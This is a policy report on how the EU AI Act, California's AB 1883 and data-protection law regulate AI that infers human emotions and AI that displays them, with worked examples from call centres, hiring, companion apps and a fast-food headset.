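# Regulating AI that reads emotions and AI that displays them

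## What it means for software to read or show emotion

Affective computing, which companies usually sell as "emotion AI", is the part of computer science that deals with human emotion. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard coined the term in the 1990s. Some of the field's products infer what a person feels from a face, a voice, a pulse or a written message. Others produce emotional expression, such as a sympathetic tone of voice, a smiling avatar or a message that reads "I missed you today". Of the 298 studies classified in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2025), 32% concerned understanding emotion and 30% concerned expressing it. Most of the rest dealt with how software might reason about emotion.

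Governments have begun to regulate both software that infers emotion and software that expresses it, mostly under separate rules. They worry that software that infers emotion could be used for surveillance, and that its measurements may not be valid. When software expresses emotion, they worry that people will grow attached to a machine that appears to care, or believe that it does. In this report, emotion inference means any automated process that attributes an emotion to a person, whatever data it uses. Emotional display means output that makes an AI system appear to feel or care, through words, voice, face or gesture.

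### From a signal to a label

Suppose a caller tells her bank that she has been putting off a decision for months, and software on the line labels her as stressed. Most such products follow much the same steps. A microphone captures the sound, and the software converts it into features, which are measurements that may vary with emotion, such as pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses. A model (a mathematical function with adjustable settings) takes those numbers and returns a label such as "stressed", usually with a score. A person or another program then acts on the label, perhaps by passing the call to a senior employee or putting a note in the caller's file.

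The model gets its settings from examples that people have labelled. In Intel's *Do They See What We See?*, for example, three annotators with psychology degrees graded the emotion in each voice snippet as not present, mildly present or intensely present, and had to reach a consensus. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches such labels as closely as possible. Engineers used to choose the features by hand, but today's neural networks learn them during training. A large general-purpose model often needs no special training, since a developer can ask it in a prompt how the writer of a message seems to feel.

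A label made this way records what annotators perceived in a recording, which may differ from what the speaker felt. Annotators also disagree. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) argues that part of this disagreement would remain however many annotators one hired, so a high score for a single clip is not evidence that the software has recovered what the emotion meant to the person who had it. If the bank's software returns "stressed, 0.87", the number shows how strongly the model favours that label. It does not mean that 87 in 100 such callers would say they felt stressed.

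How an emotion label is used matters at least as much as how the model produced it. In *Your chatbot doesn't care about you. That's the good news*, published by Chatbots Behaving Badly, the commentator Markus Brinsa points out that a mood score for routing support tickets raises different questions from a camera that purports to infer an employee's state of mind. The employee has more to lose, even though the computation may be much the same in both cases.

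### Faces, voices, bodies and text

A camera system finds the face in an image and tracks the brows, eyelids and lips, sometimes along with posture and gesture. It can work at a distance, without the person's cooperation or even knowledge. Voice systems use the sound of speech, separately from the words, and any telephone can supply the input. But everyday speech tends to carry weak, neutral or ambiguous emotional cues. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and describes an experimental voice assistant that infers the user's emotional state.

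Physiological systems need contact with the body. A ring or watch can measure heart rate and skin conductance (how well the skin carries a small electric current, which rises with sweating), and laboratory equipment can also measure the electrical activity of the brain or facial muscles. Zall and colleagues note that such signals reflect the autonomic nervous system, which runs without conscious control. This makes them hard to fake, but they are not easy to interpret, because heart rate rises with fear, delight and physical exertion.

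Text is the easiest input to obtain, since companies already store so much of it. Text sentiment analysis infers emotion or attitude from the word choice, sentence structure and context of a person's writing, such as reviews, social-media posts and chat logs. Many newer systems are multimodal, meaning they combine several kinds of input, since a facial expression may help when the words are ambiguous.

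The AI Act, the broad law on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act uses that term for personal data that come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. The meaning of typed or spoken words is not biometric data, so whether software that analyses a phone call falls under the definition can depend on whether it uses the recording or a transcript.

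### How software displays emotion

The simplest way for software to show emotion is through its wording. A chatbot answers a complaint with "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" because its language model was trained on vast amounts of text in which people answer complaints that way. Developers then strengthen or weaken this tendency through further training and standing instructions that set the chatbot's persona.

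Developers can also set the tone of synthetic speech. With the voice models in Google's *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities*, they can request anything from "cheerful and optimistic" to "somber and serious". Users may soon have the same control. In July 2026 Google was testing options that let people adjust the warmth, energy, formality and speed of its Gemini assistant, according to Pal (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*. ChatGPT's current voice mode can also say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking, which would signal attention in a human listener. Avatars and robots add facial expressions and gestures, which the software has to keep in time with the speech to look natural.

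A system can also display emotion through what it brings up. A companion app may ask, unprompted, how yesterday's job interview went, or message late at night to check whether the user is all right. It may also claim feelings outright, saying that it was lonely, missed the user or is in love. Companion chatbots, which are AI systems that sustain a human-like personal relationship with a user, go furthest in making such displays (each law has its own definition of these chatbots). Their marketing can go further still. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) quotes the companion app Replika's slogan, "the AI friend to fall in love with", and notes that a competitor, Nomi, advertises its chatbots as having "a soul".

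McStay chaired the group that wrote a 2026 standard on such products for IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and the standard defines some useful terms. Weak empathy means sensing, profiling and responding to a person's emotional state without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. "Emulated empathy" describes technology that appears to have strong empathy but has only the weak kind, and McStay puts all of today's systems in this category.

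This vocabulary is apt but broad. By McStay's own account, emulated empathy is present in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm, so the term covers both a parcel-tracking bot that says it is "sorry to hear that" and an AI companion that declares its love. A legislator who wants to regulate only the companion needs a further test, such as the purpose of the product, the content of the claim, the age of the user or the effect on the user. Each of these would cover a different set of products.

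### One assistant that does both

Early voice assistants could not easily react to a speaker's tone, because the tone never reached the part of the system that composed the answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One transcribed the speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third read the reply aloud. Information could be lost between one model and the next.

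A developer can repair such a chain by passing an emotion label along it. Inworld, which sells voice software, advertises a system that does this. In the company's example, the speech-to-text stage returns the transcript with the label "stressed" and a score of 0.87. The next stage adds the label and score to the language model's instructions and directs the model to match the user's tone. The speech generator then delivers the answer more softly and slowly, with a sigh.

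Google's Gemini instead uses a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. Google Cloud says this is why one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, can interpret tone, emotion and pace. Developers have had a setting called "affective dialog", which, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, lets the model "adapt its response style to the input expression and tone". The same interface accepts video at up to one frame per second. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Wu and Ding, March 2026) announced a successor that was better at recognising pitch and pace and at adjusting its response when users expressed frustration or confusion.

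*Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) reported in September that the consumer assistant, Gemini Live, had moved to a newer model. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* limits the affective-dialog switch to the old 2.5 model and says the instructions do not apply to Gemini 3.8 Live. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model adapts to a user's tone by default or does so less than its predecessors.

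Suppose the bank's caller reaches an assistant that does adapt. She speaks fast and sounds upset, and the assistant answers in a slow, calm voice. If she settles a little or gets angrier, the next answer changes accordingly. This is a detection-display loop, in which a system infers a user's emotion and adjusts its own emotional display in response. An engineer can read, log or delete the emotion label in Inworld's chain, but a single model may never produce one. Any information about the caller's voice is held among many intermediate numbers and is apparent only in how the answer sounds, which makes it hard to apply any rule that covers systems that "infer" emotions.

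A product can also display a lot of emotion even if its maker doesn't say that it infers any. OpenAI does not present GPT-Live, the family of models behind ChatGPT's current voice mode, as labelling users' emotions. But OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance among the risks the company tested for before release, along with self-harm and sexual content. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation.

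### Where companies use it

Call centres are the established market for emotion-reading software, which scores callers for frustration and prompts the human agent or reroutes the call. AI agents increasingly take the calls instead. In hiring, vendors have sold tools that rate recorded interviews on an applicant's voice, expression or choice of words.

Staff monitoring often starts with a system set up for another purpose. A call-centre system that tracks the customer's mood also picks up the employee's voice, so a manager can use it to grade how cheerful the employee sounds. Other employers run sentiment analysis on internal messages or survey answers. Driver monitoring, which Inoshita counts among the common uses, becomes staff monitoring when the driver is at work.

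Games display emotion, through their characters' voices, more than they infer it, though some developers have experimented with games that respond to a player's pulse or face. Wearables supply the physiological data. At the 2026 World AI Conference in China, reporters for the business-news outlet Yicai (第一财经) saw a ring that turns the wearer's emotional state into digital feedback and a tutoring system that changes its script and pace with the pupil's mood. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), their article, adds that noise in the hall and visitors' chance expressions made such systems less stable and less accurate.

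The relationship itself is the product that AI companion apps offer. They can simulate friendship, romance or therapy, according to the summary of the field in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, and some users turn to them for relief from loneliness or for conversation without judgment. People also use ordinary AI assistants in this way, so the market is wider than the apps marketed as companions.

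### Five legal tools

The AI Act's requirements depend on whether a party is a system's provider, which develops or markets it, or its deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software firm sells an emotion-scoring tool to the bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The caller and the employee who takes the call are neither. A company that builds and runs its own companion app may be both provider and deployer.

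A prohibition bans a practice outright, usually in a defined setting. For example, it might bar employers from inferring employees' emotions from their faces. Officials don't have to decide whether a given product works well enough, but whether the ban applies to it depends on how the law defines the practice. A vendor may try to avoid that definition by analyzing transcripts instead of recordings, or by renaming the output "engagement".

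The AI Act allows high-risk systems subject to duties on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Regulators take a similar approach to machinery and medical devices, and it suits products whose performance can be measured. It fits emotion inference less well, because a provider can report excellent accuracy against annotators' labels and still know little about what people felt.

Disclosure rules are legal duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or that a system is reading their emotions. These rules cost little and allow the practice to continue, on the assumption that informed people can protect themselves. That may be true of a customer who can hang up, but a job applicant who learns that software is scoring the interview has only poor options, and users of AI companions generally already know that they are talking to software. McStay suggests, among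 other measures, a stronger version in which the product displays an explanation of weak empathy when a user signs up and again during long sessions.

A design duty requires a company to make a system behave in a certain way, or to prevent it from doing so. For example, a chatbot must not claim to have feelings, or must direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. Some of these duties are in tension with limits on inference. McStay also wants companion systems to detect early signs of dependency and steer distressed users toward human help, which requires the system to infer distress first.

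Bans on unfair or deceptive practices are part of general consumer law and need not mention emotion or AI. To enforce them, an authority, or in some places a consumer, must show after the fact that a company misled people or treated them unfairly. The same ban can apply to a vendor that exaggerates how well its software detects emotions and to a companion app that shows users pleading messages to stop them from canceling their subscriptions. Because these bans are so broad, companies learn what is prohibited one case at a time, often years after a product's release.

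Legal scholars have proposed other approaches, including product liability, licences for AI engineers, and medical-device rules for therapy chatbots. Product liability overlaps with the tools above. A claim that a company failed to warn its users works much like a disclosure rule, and a claim of defective design works much like a design duty, except that a court decides what the duty requires after someone has been harmed.

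## The EU AI Act's rules on reading emotion

The European Union uses three of these tools on software that reads emotion. The AI Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and education, with narrow exceptions, and treats most other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. It also requires deployers to tell people that such a system is operating on them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes guidelines on how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

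### The definition

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose and its use of biometric data. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

Under the Act, a system's purpose is whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A vendor that sells a "frustration score" has therefore declared the purpose of inferring emotion. Conversational voice models are harder to classify. Google's documentation for an older Gemini model described a setting that adapts replies to the user's tone, which comes close to declaring that purpose. A company that writes nothing about tone could deny having it, even if its model reacts to an upset voice in the same way.

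The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which treats data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Under the AI Act, a caller's pitch and volume qualify even if the software never tries to identify her. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also count gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and keystrokes.

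Recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, gives eleven examples of emotions, from happiness and sadness to contempt and amusement. The Commission reads the list broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling an angry expression an "attitude". The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers from the smiles that a newsreader is happy is an emotion recognition system. The exclusion is easy to exploit, because a manager who receives only the smile count can infer for herself that the newsreader is happy.

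Attention is hard to classify under this scheme. The Commission does not count a camera that detects when a driver "loses focus" as emotion recognition, because drowsiness is a physical state. Yet it does count software that infers pupils' interest and attention, and devices that measure workers' boredom. So software that tracks much the same eye movements may be classed as detecting a physical state in a lorry but an emotion in a classroom.

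### Why the ban covers work and education

Recital 44 gives two kinds of reason for the ban, one of which is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The recital lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition as its key shortcomings. An expression is a reliable sign of an emotion if it regularly accompanies that emotion, and a specific sign if it accompanies no other emotion. The link generalises if it holds across people and situations. The Commission supports these doubts by citing an American Civil Liberties Union article about a 2019 research review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett.

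The recital also cites concerns about discrimination and intrusion into privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. These concerns are most serious where one side has power over the other, as in workplaces and schools.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but allows a shop to scan its customers' faces. Doubts about the science apply equally in shops, so the ban's limits are explained by the power that employers have over workers and schools have over students. Better software would therefore remove only part of the case for the ban. An employer with a perfectly accurate reading of every worker's mood would still hold that information about people who could not easily refuse to give it.

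### How far the ban reaches

Article 5(1)(f) contains the ban. The Commission breaks it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it;
- the system infers emotions;
- this happens in the area of the workplace or of education and training institutions;
- the system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

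A vendor can therefore break the ban by selling a system for such use, and an employer by using one.

The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data, although Article 3(39) defines a narrower term, "emotion recognition system". Taken literally, the ban would cover an employer that used AI to score the mood of staff emails. The Commission nevertheless limits it to inferences from biometric data, so that its scope matches that of the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, had already described the ban this way in its December 2024 response to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority.

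As a result, the ban allows an employer to infer an employee's mood from the content of what she types, but not from her typing pattern. The Commission gives a mild example of permitted text analysis, software that determines the tone of an article, but it also states in general terms that inferring emotions or sentiments from anything other than biometric data is out of scope. The employer has as much power over the employee whichever data it uses, so a court might well find the literal reading closer to the ban's purpose. Text-based scoring of applicants or staff can still be high-risk under the Act's separate heading on employment.

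The guidelines define "workplace" broadly, to include warehouses, shops, cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces, whether workers are employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers. Job applicants are also covered, because the imbalance of power exists before anyone signs a contract. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban applies throughout the employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. Vendors can't lawfully sell EU employers software that infers an applicant's emotions from the voice or face in a recorded interview. The Commission also considers it illegal to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even though employers would typically do so to prevent conflict.

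In education, the ban covers public and private institutions, online and in person, for students of any age. It also covers admissions tests and vocational training. A student may choose to use a language app that reads her emotions, but her college may not require her to use it. Similarly, a school might be barred from using a tutoring system that adapts to a pupil's facial expression, even if the pupil could legally use it at home.

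The Act's text makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission also allows emotion recognition for some training. Call-centre workers may use it for their own training if the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect their assessment or promotion. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role-play on similar terms. These uses carry less risk, but employees can do little to check where the results go.

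### Medical and safety uses

The Commission reads those two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. General monitoring of stress at work and systems meant to detect burnout or depression among staff do not qualify either. An employer therefore cannot rely on the argument it would be most likely to make, that it measures employees' feelings for their own good.

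An employer may measure anxiety or concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, for example when someone operates hazardous machinery or handles chemicals. It may not use the data to judge the person's performance. It must also limit the monitoring in time and scale and consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The need for monitoring must be objective, so the employer's own business needs do not count. As one safeguard, the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use in advance.

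The guidelines also accept emotion recognition to help employees or students with autism and to improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. When software helps an autistic employee understand her colleagues, it analyses the colleagues' faces or voices, so the exception allows inferences about people with no medical need of their own. The Commission calls this a medical use but does not mention the CE mark, and it is unclear whether such an aid would need one.

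### Intentions, moods and bystanders

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions emotions but not intentions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes both. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, so that an employer may not use software meant to detect from an employee's voice whether she plans to resign. The wording of the ban could be read more narrowly, but that argument is hard to make for a company that also relies on the definition to keep written text outside the ban.

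Software that measures a group's mood counts as emotion recognition only if it infers the emotions of individuals. A system that measures the general noise and mood level in a station doesn't do this, but one that counts angry faces does. By the same logic, an employer could not avoid the ban by displaying only a team's average mood if the software calculated it from each member's face or voice.

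Many products infer emotions as a secondary function. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly does something else, such as transcribing meetings, but can also infer emotions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a college may use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but the ban applies if the college also uses it to detect anxiety, so a secondary function apparently counts once someone uses it. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that the capability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply when a provider places a product on the market. Read literally, that could include many general-purpose voice models sold to employers.

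When a system aimed at other people also records staff, however, the Commission looks at the system's main objective. For example, software that scans a football stadium for aggression will also scan the security staff. The Commission accepts that deployers cannot avoid this completely, and it exempts such systems from the ban because their primary aim is not to assess employees. Deployers must still put safeguards in place and make sure that employees suffer no adverse effects. The condition is stricter for cameras that look for suspicious customers in a supermarket or bank, where the operator must ensure that no employees are tracked.

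The bank's call centre falls between these examples. It may analyse the customer's voice, but an employee is on the line too. If a manager used the software to grade how patient the employee sounded, the ban would clearly apply. It is less clear whether it applies if the software scores both voices and nobody looks at the employee's score. An authority could excuse this as an unavoidable side effect, or decide that the bank should have configured the software to ignore its staff.

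### High-risk systems, and what falls outside

Point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban, including those used at work or in education for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the consequences product by product.

A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover profiling, which in EU law means the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, so few systems that score an individual's emotions are likely to qualify. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. Dividing the product into parts does not change it either, because the Commission would assess components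 that serve a joint purpose as one system. In a chain like Inworld's, where one component labels the caller "stressed" and another composes the reply, the classification would cover the whole chain.

The table below sorts cases from both sets of guidelines. "Outside" means only that the rules on emotion recognition do not apply. Exam monitoring, for example, can still be high-risk under the Act's heading on education.

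| Treatment | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam or voice | Workplace |
| Banned | A recruiter infers applicants' emotions from their faces or voices | The workplace includes recruitment |
| Banned | A school infers pupils' interest and attention from their faces | Education |
| Banned | An employer monitors general stress levels or looks for burnout | Too general for the medical or safety exception |
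| High-risk | A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | Customers are not workers |
| High-risk | A smart watch infers the wearer's mood from heart rate or voice | It makes no difference that only the wearer sees the result |
| High-risk | A game studio measures players' frustration from faces and posture | Improving the game still involves inferring emotion |
| High-risk | Cameras at a concert look for an aggressive mood in the crowd | The system screens individuals to assess the crowd |
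| High-risk | A police body camera flags an "aggressive posture" | The system infers anger from physical cues |
| Outside | A car detects that its driver is drowsy | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Outside | A broadcaster counts its newsreaders' smiles | The system detects an expression but infers no emotion |
| Outside | Software infers the tone of an article from its text | No biometric data |
| Outside | Exam software tracks where students look | The system infers no emotion |

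The high-risk category is broad. It covers both a watch that tells its wearer she may be sad and a police camera that predicts a fight. It also covers marketing uses, such as a billboard that chooses its advertisement by reading a passer-by's face. The Commission notes that such marketing uses may violate the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the classifications based on the draft could still change.

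### Companions that listen or watch

In the draft, the Commission notes that the Act does not specifically classify "language-based AI social companions" as high-risk. But a companion would be high-risk if its provider intended it to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, for example during voice or video calls. The draft cites point 1(b) of Annex III here, but that point covers sorting people by sensitive attributes such as ethnic origin, so the Commission apparently meant point 1(c).

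A companion that works only by text therefore stays outside these rules, however much it infers from a user's messages. Once the user switches to a voice call, the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The watch example suggests that a companion company couldn't defend itself by saying that the inference stays between the chatbot and the user. But the draft does not explain how an authority should treat a single model that responds to tone without ever producing an emotion label. The case for high-risk status is strong if the company advertises that its companion "hears how you feel". Without such a claim, an authority would have to look for the purpose in the technical documentation.

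The emotions a companion displays do not affect any of this. Declaring its love in every call does not by itself make a voice companion high-risk, but even a companion with a flat voice may be high-risk if its provider designed it to infer the user's emotions.

### The duty to give notice

Article 50(3) requires deployers of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. It exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. A police force might therefore not have to tell people that its body cameras are scanning for signs of anger.

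The notice can be very short. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it need not state the system's purpose. The deployer must give notice whether the software analyses people live or from a recording. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, published in July 2026, require notice no later than the person's first exposure. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, mentions standardised icons as one possible form, provided people will recognise them.

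If the bank uses such a system on its callers, it must tell them so at the start of the call. This rule does not require the bank to explain that the score decides who gets transferred to a senior employee, although data-protection law may require more. Giving notice does not make a banned use lawful, as Stephenson Harwood points out, so an employer that uses a banned system breaks the law even if it puts up a sign in the office.

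The duty to notify people falls on deployers, and the Act does not count people who use a system for purely personal purposes as deployers. In a game that analyses players' faces, an example used by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the studio must notify players if it runs the analysis itself. The rule is harder to apply to a mood-sensing watch, because the wearer is not a deployer and the manufacturer owes a notice only if it operates the system under its own authority, for example by processing the data on its servers.

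Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to chatbots whether or not they infer emotion.

### What applies now

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the duty to give notice since 2 August 2026. The Commission confirms that notices about emotion recognition have no grace period, so deployers of older systems must give them too.

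The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before the deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators blamed delays in appointing national authorities and in preparing technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation.

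Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market by 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Parliament and Council add that the provider need only have sold one unit of that type and model by then. A vendor that launches a call-centre tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the duties. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because vendors of AI software often replace the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

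The postponed duties are the ones that address the doubts in recital 44. A bank that scores its callers' anger must already tell them, but the AI Act does not yet require the vendor to document how accurate the scores are, or the bank to assign someone to oversee them. From December 2027, emotion recognition will face closer scrutiny than most of the uses listed in Annex III. Biometrics is the only one of the annex's eight areas in which an outside body may have to assess a system before it is sold, and the 2026 amendment gives emotion recognition its own category for appointing such bodies.

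### Fines and enforcement

A company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The maximum fine for failing to give notice is €15 million or 3%, according to the Commission. By comparison, Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk types. The penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025, so the ban applied for its first six months without any fines under the Act.

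National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcing. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible when one company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore normally handle a complaint about how ChatGPT's voice mode treats its users' emotions. A complaint about the bank's use of a vendor's emotion-scoring tool would go to a national authority.

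The AI Office has begun to use its powers, though the best-known inquiries do not concern emotion recognition. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It would be hard to predict the outcome of an emotion recognition case from the guidelines alone, particularly if the case involved written text, a secondary function or staff recorded along with customers.

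## Workplace bans and data rules beyond the AI Act

California will ban emotion inference at work from 1 January 2027 under Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The Commission reads the EU ban as limited to biometric data, but the wording of the California law has no such limit. Data-protection law is older than both bans and applies to far more than workplaces. Hungary's regulator used it against a bank's emotion-scoring software in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

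### What California prohibits

The statute, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces in full, adds four sections to the state's Labor Code. An employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also may not use a workplace surveillance tool to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system. A workplace surveillance tool is any system or device that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. The definition covers email-monitoring software as well as cameras and microphones.

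Supporters of the bill had call centres in mind, among other workplaces. In *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the April draft, the California Federation of Labor Unions describes software that checked whether call-centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report on which workers the software had corrected most often. The committee also mentions Teramind, a monitoring platform that lets employers set alerts for "toxic" tone or language in communications.

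The March draft of California's AB 1883 would have allowed software that scores the mood of an employee's emails. It defined emotion recognition technology as AI that analyses a worker's biometric data and physical state, such as facial expression, vocal intonation or heart rate (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *AB 1883*, 2026). Legislators removed this definition in April and never restored it. An Associated Press report, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), still describes the law as a ban on predictions from biometric data, but the final text contains no such limit. The law appears to prohibit the email software, though no court has yet interpreted it.

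Legislators narrowed the bill in other respects. They dropped limits on gait and facial recognition and a ban on inferring that workers were engaging in legally protected activity, such as union organising. An employer that uses AI to predict who will join a union therefore violates AB 1883 only if the software also infers those workers' emotional states.

The safety clause in California's AB 1883 is ambiguous. It lets an employer use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety, or only that ordinary security cameras remain legal. *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) takes the second view, and the bill's history supports it. The April draft allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about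 emotion. The summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that a later draft exempted any use "to ensure safety", and that legislators then deleted the exemption. But the first reading fits the grammar better. If a bus company wanted to detect rage in its drivers, California would either allow it without further conditions or forbid it, depending on the reading, whereas the EU's safety exception requires the monitoring to be necessary and limited in time and scale.

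A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft and of products for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

California's Labor Commissioner can investigate employers, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can also sue. They can seek injunctions, punitive damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Earlier drafts let employees sue, but Senate Appropriations Committee amendments removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A clause on penalties still lists employees among those who may recover them, but doesn't expressly let them sue.

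The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the law does not define. Barnes & Thornburg suggest that an authority might count employees, uses or incidents. Suppose a bank scores the voices of 200 call-centre agents who each take 40 calls a day. The maximum penalty is $100,000 if each agent counts as one violation, but $4 million for a single day if each call does.

### How the two bans differ

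| | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Binds | Vendors, employers and educational institutions | Public and private employers, including labour contractors and their clients |
| Protects | Workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and students | Employees |
| Data | Biometric data, according to the Commission | Anything a workplace surveillance tool collects, including communications |
| Bans | Inferring emotions and, according to the Commission, intentions | Recognising, inferring or predicting emotional states, and collecting neural data |
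| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Safety, to an unclear extent, and some federally regulated aviation and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $500 per violation, plus any punitive damages |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

California's law probably does not cover job applicants. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer", and employing someone means engaging, suffering or permitting that person to work. An applicant in a recorded interview is not yet working for the employer. The March draft had defined employers partly by their control over access to "job opportunities", but the final text omits those words. A vendor may therefore be able to sell a Californian employer software that scores applicants' faces, though it could not lawfully sell the software for that purpose in the EU.

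Independent contractors also lost the express protection they had in earlier drafts, after business groups objected to including them. Agency staff have more protection because the law treats both the agency and the company that uses them as employers. Students are not covered unless they are also employees.

The advantage of California's law over the EU's AI Act is that it covers written text. Office workers produce far more text than video of their faces, and employers can analyse it without installing new equipment. But California's law doesn't define "emotional state". The AI Act's recitals list examples of emotions and exclude pain and fatigue, so a Californian court will have less guidance than a European one when an employer argues that its software measures only "engagement" or "professionalism".

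### Burger King's headset

In February 2026 Burger King was testing a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reports that the assistant talks to employees through their headsets, tells them how to make menu items and can track when they say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". The company told her that these words were among "many signals to help managers understand service patterns" and that it did not intend to score individuals. It planned to offer the wider system to all its US restaurants later that year.

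Burger King's AI agent, Patty, listens from when a customer pulls up to order until the car drives away, according to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*. In CX Today's *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*, the company says it aggregates the results by team.

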